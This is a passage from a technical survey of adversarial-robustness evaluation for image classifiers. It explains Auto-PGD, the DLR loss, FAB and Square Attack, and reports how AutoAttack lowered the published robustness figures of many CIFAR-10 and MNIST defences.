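Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had shown how much the settings can matter. They attacked MNIST networks on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.3. One network had been trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, and another with PGD examples.

| Training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same with 10,000 restarts |
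|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD examples | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The settings in the first column were the usual ones for MNIST. Forty steps of 0.01 cover 0.4, too little to cross a ball 0.6 wide. The second column changes both the step size and the number of steps, so it doesn't separate their effects, but together they account for more than 30 points on the first network. Mosbach and colleagues recommended an exhaustive search over both settings, followed by many restarts.

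Poor step sizes still weaken PGD. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, PGD was weaker than single-step FGSM when it used steps of 0.01, and stronger only with steps of 0.05 or more.

Croce and Hein found two further faults. First, PGD uses the same step size whether it runs for 20 steps or 1,000. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps gave no better final results. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength. Second, PGD doesn't adjust its step size based on its progress, so it keeps taking steps of the same size even after it has begun to alternate between two points.

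### The Auto-PGD algorithm

Let $f$ be the loss that the attack tries to raise, $\eta$ the current step size, and $P$ the operation that returns a picture to the allowed region (projection onto the ball and clipping to valid pixels). Under an ℓ∞ limit, Auto-PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting picture $x^0$ in the ball and set the step size to $\eta = 2\varepsilon$.
2. Take one ordinary PGD step to reach $x^1$.
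3. For every later step, compute where an ordinary PGD step would lead, $z = P\big(x^k + \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla f(x^k))\big)$. Then go three quarters of the way there and add a quarter of the previous move:

$$x^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big).$$

4. Keep a copy of the picture with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
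6. After halving it, continue from the picture with the highest loss.
7. Stop when the chosen number of steps is used up.

The ball is $2\varepsilon$ wide, so a first step of that size moves every colour value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed interval. The result resembles an FGSM example, except that the gradient is computed at a random point.

The quarter of the previous move that Auto-PGD adds to each step is called momentum. Suppose a colour value has just risen from 124 to 126, and a PGD step would now lower it by 4, to 122. Auto-PGD instead changes it by $0.75 \times (-4) + 0.25 \times 2 = -2.5$, to 123.5. Croce and Hein added momentum because the early steps are so large.

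The earlier example, with a margin of $0.2 - \delta + \delta^2$ and a budget of 1, shows the effect. With a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ and no momentum, PGD would alternate between $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$, and the model classifies both inputs correctly. If Auto-PGD starts from $\delta = 0$, it moves to 1, then −0.25, then 0.375, where the margin is −0.03 and the model is wrong.

Like PGD, Auto-PGD needs one forward and one backward pass per step. In Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, each image has its own step size, so an image that is still making progress keeps its large steps while another in the same batch moves on to smaller ones. The code also stores the gradient at the best version of each image, so the return in step 6 needs no extra passes. It saves misclassified versions separately in case a later step undoes the error.

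### When the step size shrinks

At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

The first condition alone would miss some cycles. If the loss repeatedly climbs through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and then drops back to 1, four steps in five raise it, but the search makes no progress. The second condition detects this. It doesn't apply right after a halving, so for one period only the first condition can reduce the new step size again.

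The periods between checkpoints get shorter as the run goes on. If $d_j$ is the length of period $j$ as a fraction of the total number of steps, Croce and Hein's rule amounts to

$$d_1 = 0.22, \qquad d_{j+1} = \max\{0.06,\ d_j - 0.03\}.$$

Checkpoint $j$ comes after a fraction $d_1 + \dots + d_j$ of the run, rounded up to a whole step.

The first period takes up 22% of the run. Each later one is shorter by 3% of the run, until the length reaches a minimum of 6%. For 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and the schedule is:

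| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Increases needed to keep the step size | Step size if halved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.13/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.06/255 |

The checkpoints get closer together towards the end of the run because the attack searches widely at first and later refines the best image it has found. Croce and Hein wanted a long early stage, with large steps that carry the search across the whole ball, because random restarts had shown how much a wide search can help PGD. In the later stage, frequent checkpoints allow the step size to fall quickly, from 1/255 to an eighth of that between steps 70 and 93. The last checkpoint hardly matters, since at most one step follows it.

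The checkpoint schedule scales with the number of steps, so longer runs also explore for longer. In a 1,000-step run, the first checkpoint comes at step 220. Using 1,000 images and adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD runs of 25 to 1,000 steps with PGD runs that had the same momentum and one of seven fixed step sizes, from $2\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/100$. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every length. Its longer runs increased the loss more slowly at first but ended higher, while PGD levelled off at a lower loss whatever the step size.

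Calling Auto-PGD "parameter-free" is a slight exaggeration, since the algorithm contains half a dozen chosen numbers. But Croce and Hein used the same numbers for every model, so the evaluator sets only the number of steps. Later researchers have mostly kept the step-size rule. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) changes the direction of the steps but halves their size under the same two conditions, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes Auto-PGD in its 2020 form.

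### How cross-entropy can lose its gradient

A good step size is no help if the gradient is zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i \;-\; (1 - p_y)\, \nabla_x z_y .$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish.

Suppose a four-class model gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 keeps the classes in the same order for every image, so the new model makes the same decisions and has the same robust accuracy.

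| | Logits (5, 3, 1, 0) | Logits (500, 300, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.86 | 1 |
| Weights of the four logits in the gradient | −0.138, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Margin | 2 | 200 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The zeros in the right-hand column come from rounding. The second class has a probability of $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, but the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$. With exact arithmetic, PGD under an ℓ∞ limit would still work, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But the rounded gradient is zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the computed step leaves the picture unchanged. A defender could therefore raise a model's accuracy under PGD by multiplying its last layer by 100.

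Small logits make the gradient give every wrong class about the same weight. Dividing the original logits by 100 gives the four classes probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, even though the second class is much closer to winning than the third or fourth. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) rescaled a model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that its accuracy under PGD changed markedly.

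Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), which classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy only to 79.67% with cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. The cross-entropy attack was weak because of the gradient rather than the step size, since Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD all left accuracy at exactly 78.94% when run with cross-entropy and five restarts. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much better estimate of worst-case accuracy.

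### The DLR loss

The margin loss avoids the exponentials that cause this rounding, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein thought that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They wanted a loss that stays the same when a defender adds a constant to all the logits or multiplies them by a positive number, since neither changes the model's decisions. Write $m$ for the margin and $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq z_{(3)} \geq \dots$ for the logits in descending order. The DLR loss is then

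$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{m}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others, so the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive number scales both equally, so the loss stays the same. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$, and after multiplication by 100 it is still $-200/400 = -0.5$. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive only when the model is wrong.

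The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would give the loss no gradient on correctly classified images. For those images, $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ is the margin itself, so the loss would always be −1.

Because the loss depends on the third logit, an attack can raise the loss without reducing the margin. If the attack raises the second logit in the example from 3 to 4, the loss rises to −0.25 and the model is closer to an error. If it instead lowers the third logit from 1 to 0, the loss still rises, to −0.4, but the margin stays at 2. Part of the perturbation can therefore go toward changing the score of a class that doesn't affect the decision. Croce and Hein present this as an advantage, since the loss is higher for pictures in which the second class is well above the third and close to the first.

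To aim at a particular wrong class $t$, they changed both parts:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x, y, t) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)} .$$

With the old denominator, the loss would again be stuck at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class. Using the average of the third and fourth logits instead prevents this. In the example, the loss with the third class as the target is $-4/4.5 \approx -0.89$, and it changes when any of the logits involved changes.

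The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four. Changing the formula can't extend it to two classes while keeping it unaffected by shifting or positively rescaling the logits. With only two logits, such a loss can depend only on which one is higher, so it is constant on each side of the decision boundary and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow.

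A full targeted attack runs once for each of several target classes. Croce and Hein used the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. They compared this attack with five restarts of the untargeted version on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of the models, by as much as 12.5 points. It also used nearly twice as many steps, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. On MNIST, it was weaker than the untargeted version on six of nine models. According to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack*, a catalogue page that reproduces the project's release notes, Croce and Hein made the targeted version standard in August 2020 to improve speed and accuracy and to handle datasets with many classes.

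### Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD

To test the algorithm and the loss separately, Croce and Hein ran both Auto-PGD and PGD with each of three losses, namely cross-entropy, the margin loss and the untargeted DLR loss. They tested six versions of PGD, using fixed step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. They attacked 43 published models trained for robustness under an ℓ∞ limit.

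| Loss | Models where Auto-PGD matched or beat all six | Average accuracy under PGD | Average accuracy under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The PGD averages are for momentum with steps of $\varepsilon/4$, which was most often the best of the six versions. The counts in the second column are a harder test for Auto-PGD, because they compare it with the best version on each model, which an evaluator could find only by running all six.

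Auto-PGD improved on the best fixed setting by only one or two points on average, and the gains were small on most adversarially trained models. For example, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.56%, compared with 44.81% for the best PGD setting. Its main benefit is that users don't have to find the right setting. The choice of attack and loss made little difference on the six models that Croce and Hein tested under an ℓ2 limit.

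The choice of loss seems to matter more, since switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the average accuracy by 4.4 points. But about 2.9 of those points come from two models, the network by Atzmon and colleagues and a network by Pang and colleagues. The accuracy of the second under PGD fell from 85.72% with cross-entropy to 0.53% with the margin loss. On the remaining 41 models the average difference was about 1.6 points, and on some of them cross-entropy gave the stronger attack. Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss left the network of Mądry and colleagues with 46.03% accuracy, 1.5 points more than with cross-entropy.

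The margin and DLR losses have similar averages, but the margin loss had worse failures. With the best attack for each model, the margin loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR and never more than 5 points less. The margin loss did better than DLR on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, so that network is evidence against cross-entropy but not for DLR over the margin loss.

### Where Auto-PGD lost

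With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did worse than at least one version of PGD on 11 models. The difference was less than 0.1 points on five of them and between 2 and 7 points on the other six. On five of those six, PGD did clearly best with its largest step, $2\varepsilon$, which was usually the worst choice elsewhere.

Feature scattering, a CIFAR-10 defence published by Zhang and Wang in 2019, is typical of the defences on which PGD with large steps beats Auto-PGD. PGD reduced its accuracy to 66.79% with steps of $\varepsilon/4$ and to 57.31% with steps of $2\varepsilon$, while Auto-PGD reduced it to 62.03%. Croce and Hein suggest that such defences distort the loss surface so much that following the gradient in small steps doesn't work. In that case, PGD with very large steps is roughly a random search with some guidance from the gradient. Auto-PGD also starts with very large steps,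 but it halves them when progress stalls, which makes the search worse on these models.

All three figures for feature scattering were far too high. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced the accuracy to 37.29%, so changing the loss helped much more than finding the best step size.

Auto-PGD and the DLR loss both work poorly on models whose output can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR. An attack that uses no gradients, one of the two that Croce and Hein later combined with Auto-PGD, reduced it to 20.44%.

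### Later alternatives to DLR

Later work supports Croce and Hein's account of the problem with cross-entropy more than it supports the loss they proposed instead. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tested cross-entropy after dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest. The attack treats that gap as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the method also works with two classes. Both sets of logits in the example above become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0), which removes the rounding problem.

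On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD left 79.12% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy, 40.15% with the rescaled version, 40.07% with the margin loss and 45.10% with DLR. Rescaling alone was therefore enough to fix cross-entropy. Rescaled cross-entropy also left lower accuracy than untargeted DLR on all 30 models in the comparison, though usually by only about a point. A likely reason is that DLR uses only three of the logits, whereas cross-entropy uses all of them.

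Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, proposed a loss equal to the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. They report that it beat the other losses on leading models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But it isn't a safe replacement on every model, because its gradient can round to zero just as that of cross-entropy does, for example with the logits (500, 300, 100, 0).

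Cross-entropy may be most useful at the start of a run. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, began Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switched to DLR. These are their results for a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy, at a budget of 8/255:

| Loss used in Auto-PGD | Accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
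| Untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Cross-entropy, then untargeted DLR | 67.67% | 276 seconds |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

The switch closed more than half the gap between the untargeted and targeted attacks without extra computation. Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy was less effective than using DLR throughout. The targeted attack was still the strongest of the four, but it took seven times as long.

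## AutoAttack and the re-test of published defences (2020)

Auto-PGD chooses its own step size, but it still follows gradients, and some models' gradients don't help it find adversarial examples. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein therefore added two attacks of other kinds and called the combination AutoAttack. An evaluator supplies only a model, test images, a norm and a budget. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, but didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers to find out what such a test would have changed.

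### Four attacks with fixed budgets

The last column counts forward and backward passes through the network for an image that survives every run.

| Attack | Runs | Length of each run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | about 2,700 |
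| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The total is about 9,700 passes, and Square Attack accounts for just over half of them.

AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds, so the released program runs them in the order of the table and gives each one only the images that have survived so far. For example, the public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which needs the fewest passes, fools it on 4,239 of these, leaving 4,475 for the nine targeted runs. A weak model takes little time to test because few images remain after the first attacks. For their own study, Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on all the images to compare the attacks.

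AutoAttack uses a targeted version of FAB mainly to save computation. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every class's logit at each step, or 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. The targeted version computes only the gradient of the difference between the correct class's logit and the target's, and any wrong answer still counts as a success. The targeted version also reduced accuracy further than five restarts of the untargeted version on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models.

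### How FAB follows the decision boundary

PGD searches for a change to the image that raises the loss, within a ball of fixed size. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the evaluator then checks whether that change is within the allowed size. Croce and Hein introduced FAB in 2019 in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

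The decision boundary between the correct class $y$ and a target class $t$ is the set of pictures on which their logits are equal. FAB approximates it with a flat surface, using the gradient at the current picture. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the distance from the current picture to that surface is

$$d = \frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\sum_i |g_i|}, \qquad \text{where} \quad g = \nabla_x (z_y - z_t).$$

For an ℓ2 limit, the denominator is the Euclidean length of $g$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the distance stays the same.

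The four-input linear classifier from the section on FGSM shows the first step. Its score was 0.12 and the absolute values of its weights add up to 1.4, so the boundary is $0.12/1.4 \approx 0.086$ away. FAB goes 5% further to make sure it crosses the boundary, changing each input by 0.09. The score becomes $0.12 - 1.4 \times 0.09 = -0.006$, so the model's prediction is now wrong.

A neural network's boundary is curved, so one step is rarely enough. With the settings that Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, each further step works like this:

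1. Compute the flat approximation at the current picture.
2. Find the nearest valid picture on it to the current picture, and the nearest one to the original.
3. Extend both of these moves by 5%, and take a weighted average of the two end points. The one reached from the original gets a weight of at most 10%.
4. If the model mislabels the result, save it if it is the closest error so far. Then shrink the change by 10% and continue from there.

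After the last step, FAB searches the straight line between the original image and the closest error for an error that is closer still.

The pull towards the original in step 3 keeps the search from drifting away along the boundary. Its weight is small because the approximation is accurate only near the current picture, and the weight shrinks as that picture nears the boundary. DeepFool, an older attack, used the same flat approximation but had no such pull and stopped at the first error, which was often much further from the original than necessary.

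FAB has no step size to tune, and one run tests an image at every budget. AutoAttack tests only one budget, so it doesn't use the second advantage. In a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues (2020), the logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. PGD left this network with 90.2% accuracy, and FAB left it with 0.3%.

FAB's advantage over PGD was less consistent on other models. With 100 restarts for each attack, average accuracy in 30 ℓ∞ tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 45.5% under FAB and 46.1% under PGD. Under ℓ2 limits, the averages were 35.6% for FAB and 44.9% for PGD. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger under both limits.

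### How Square Attack searches without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispensed with gradients altogether. Their attack changes part of the picture at random, asks the model for its logits, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. **Stripes.** Divide the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by the full $\varepsilon$, choosing at random.
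2. **Square.** Pick a random position for a square of a given size. For each colour, choose at random between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, and set the change to that value throughout the square.
3. **Test.** Run the model on the new picture. If the margin is lower than before, keep the square, and otherwise restore the old picture.
4. **Repetition.** Return to step 2 until the model is wrong or the queries have run out.

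The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover about 80% of the image, and this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the side of the square therefore shrinks from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and finally 4. The schedule comes from a 10,000-query attack, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries and so skips the last two reductions.

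The rounding defence from the section on failed defences can't stop this search. That model rounded 0.62 to 0.6 and misclassified anything below 0.55, and its zero gradient kept PGD from moving. With a budget of 0.1, Square Attack starts at either 0.52 or 0.72. Starting at 0.52 causes an error immediately, because 0.52 rounds to 0.5. If the attack starts at 0.72, each query has an even chance of trying 0.52, so it will almost certainly succeed within a few queries.

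Squares suit networks that process images with small filters. A change can alter a filter's output most when it covers the whole area that the filter processes. If an attacker may change 36 pixels, a 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle in 14, and a 3 × 12 rectangle in 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ordinary ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries per image on average, while squares with one sign per colour took 73. On another ordinary network, the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

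An ℓ2 limit caps the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the attack has to reduce the change in one place to increase it in another. It picks two square windows, removes the existing change from one, and uses the allowance this frees to change the other.

A search like this can beat PGD when gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples. PGD had needed 10,000 restarts to reduce the accuracy of the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing to 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6%. PGD did better on a CIFAR-10 network also trained with logit squeezing, where 100 restarts left 1.7% accuracy and Square Attack left 7.2%. The gap was clearest on MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy and Square Attack left 2.4%.

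### What each attack adds

The next table shows the accuracy of four models under each attack. The models are the public network of Mądry and colleagues and three defences from 2019 and 2020, by Wang and Zhang, by Chan and colleagues, and by Jang and colleagues. The model of Jang and colleagues was trained on MNIST and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
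|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Jang and colleagues | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

The network of Chan and colleagues scored 58% accuracy against FAB alone, although its robust accuracy is close to zero. On the network of Jang and colleagues, the three gradient-based attacks all missed hundreds of adversarial examples that Square Attack found with random squares. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models in the study.

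Attacks of similar strength also succeed on different images. Wang and Zhang's model still classified 2,910 test images correctly under FAB, but the other attacks fooled it on 217 of these.

Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks, in that it never fell more than 11.9 points behind the best attack on the same model. FAB's largest gap was 58.8 points, on k-Winners-Take-All, where it found no adversarial examples. The largest gap for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89.5 points, on the network by Pang and colleagues with the large logits. The text of the AutoAttack paper gives Square Attack's largest gap as 70 points, but an appendix table shows a larger one. On an ensemble that Pang and colleagues published in 2019, Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy and targeted DLR left 0.01%.

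The variety of attacks made much less difference on ordinary adversarially trained models. For all six models with ℓ2 budgets, AutoAttack gave the same figure as targeted DLR alone, so the other three attacks fooled the models on no further images. But an evaluator can't know in advance whether a new defence will behave like these models or like the one by Chan and colleagues.

### The re-test of 49 models

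Forty-nine of the models that Croce and Hein tested were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same picture. Their designers had trained 43 for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. Most were public. The designers of a few others sent theirs privately, and Croce and Hein retrained three from the designers' code.

AutoAttack's figure was lower than the published one for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. These are six of the CIFAR-10 results, all at a budget of 8/255:

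| Defence | Clean | Published figure | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% | −2.97 |
| Local linearisation (Qin and colleagues) | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang) | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% | −23.96 |
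| Bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang) | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% | −39.97 |
| New training loss (Pang and colleagues) | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% | −31.40 |

The exception was the model by Qin and colleagues, who had tested it with 200 steps of PGD and 180 restarts. That takes up to 36,000 gradients per image, whereas AutoAttack computes at most 1,900. Their accuracy figure was 0.03 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, a difference of three images out of 10,000. Both figures are upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy, so the lower one is the better estimate.

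The test used the weights that Mądry and colleagues released publicly, which differ slightly from those in their paper. So the clean accuracy is 87.14% here rather than the paper's 87.3%, and the published figure is 47.04% rather than the 45.8% the paper gives for 20 steps of PGD.

Adversarially trained models typically lost about three points of accuracy, even when their designers had tested them carefully. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* had tuned the steps and restarts of PGD with little effect, but an attack with a different loss and nine target classes lowered its reported accuracy by almost three points.

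Pang and colleagues noticed that an attack on the cross-entropy loss was weak against their model, so they ran PGD on their own loss instead, which gave the 31.4%. This was a sensible adaptation, but it still missed adversarial examples for nearly a third of the test images.

The largest fall in accuracy was on MNIST, where a defence by Taghanaki and colleagues went from 64.25% to zero. It was one of the three models that Croce and Hein had to retrain, so their version may not behave exactly like the one in the original paper.

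Small differences also call for some caution, because some published figures come from only part of the test set. But sampling error can't explain drops of ten points or more.

Auto-PGD with targeted DLR would have exposed most of the errors on its own, as it gave a lower accuracy than the published one for 45 of the 49 models. FAB did so for 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 21 and Square Attack for 17.

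### Randomised defences

Some defences make random choices whenever they classify an image, so the same image can fool the model once and fail the next time. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to these defences. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at every step, as in Expectation over Transformation, and used the untargeted losses. Square Attack kept a change only if it lowered the average margin over 20 classifications, and stopped after 1,000 iterations. They considered FAB unsuitable for randomised models because it stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where even a slight variation in the model can undo the error. Where they ran it, it was much weaker than Auto-PGD. They measured accuracy by classifying the finished images five times and averaging the results.

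They ran nine such tests, all on CIFAR-10, and every one gave a lower accuracy than the published figure. Seven of the drops were larger than 10 points, and three were larger than 25. ME-Net, a defence by Yang and colleagues that reconstructs each image from a random part of its pixels, fell from 52.8% to 26.3% in its adversarially trained version. An ensemble by Wang, Shi and Osher held up best, with 45.6% against a published 51.5%.

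Six of the nine tests cover just three versions of one classifier, JEM by Grathwohl and colleagues, at two budgets each. Grathwohl and colleagues had published only curves for those versions, so Croce and Hein estimated the "published" figures from the numbers in a later edition of the paper.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was the strongest attack in all nine tests, even though it had failed badly on some deterministic models. Raising the cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the correct class as far as possible. An image misclassified by a wide margin is more likely to stay misclassified when the model's random choices change.

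### How the ranking changed

The re-test changed the ranking of the defences as well as lowering their scores. It included 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues rose from 17th by published figures to tenth by AutoAttack's, because seven of the networks ranked above it turned out to be less robust. Six of those seven had been in the top ten. The network with the highest published figure, 68.7%, scored 36.45% under AutoAttack and dropped to 17th. The model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* rose from third to first.

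High clean accuracy would have been a useful warning that a defence was weaker than it appeared. Seven of the 25 networks classified more than 89.9% of the unaltered images correctly, but all seven scored below 37% under AutoAttack. Several of them had appeared to combine high clean accuracy with record robustness, a combination that adversarial training had not achieved.

The top-ranked networks all used some form of adversarial training, and the first three also used additional training images. Because the networks differed in training data and size, the ranking compares finished models more than the ideas behind them, although Croce and Hein observed that larger networks weren't always more robust.

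Several research groups did not reply or could not provide a model or code, so the 35 papers aren't a representative sample. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein tested only two models, on 1,000 images each, so each accuracy figure has a typical sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points.

All the figures are also still upper bounds on robust accuracy. The bound is known to be tight for one MNIST model, whose designers trained it so that they could prove its robustness on many images. They proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. CIFAR-10 models with comparable scores had no such proofs.

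Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, compared AutoAttack with attack ensembles built by a program. The program repeatedly adds the combination of attack and step count that fools the model on the most new images per step. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each against a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran both unchanged on 45 leading defences. The ensembles matched or slightly improved on AutoAttack's results in almost all cases. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, the improvement was between 0.01 and 0.09 points. This supports AutoAttack's reliability on adversarially trained models, but it is weak evidence for defences with misleading gradients, because every attack in the ensembles uses gradients.

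FAB was on that list too, and the program did not choose it for the ℓ2 ensemble.

### Shortened versions of the protocol

A fixed protocol makes results comparable only if everyone runs all of it, and researchers with little computing power often don't. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested a new final layer for adversarially trained networks on a single graphics card. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang used a quarter of the test images, ran 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB, citing Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) as precedent for the last two changes.

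Cutting the test to 2,500 images adds random error, typically about 0.9 points in either direction at an accuracy near 70%. Using fewer steps and fewer attacks can only make a model look more robust. In a shorter run, Auto-PGD also first checks whether to halve its step size at step 9 instead of step 22. Leaving out FAB probably matters least for the adversarially trained networks themselves, because it seldom finds anything there that targeted DLR has missed.

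Wang estimates that the shortened test gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the full one, and argues that comparisons remain fair because every model is tested with the same settings. The new layer raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, and by 0.4 points (ten images) to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100.

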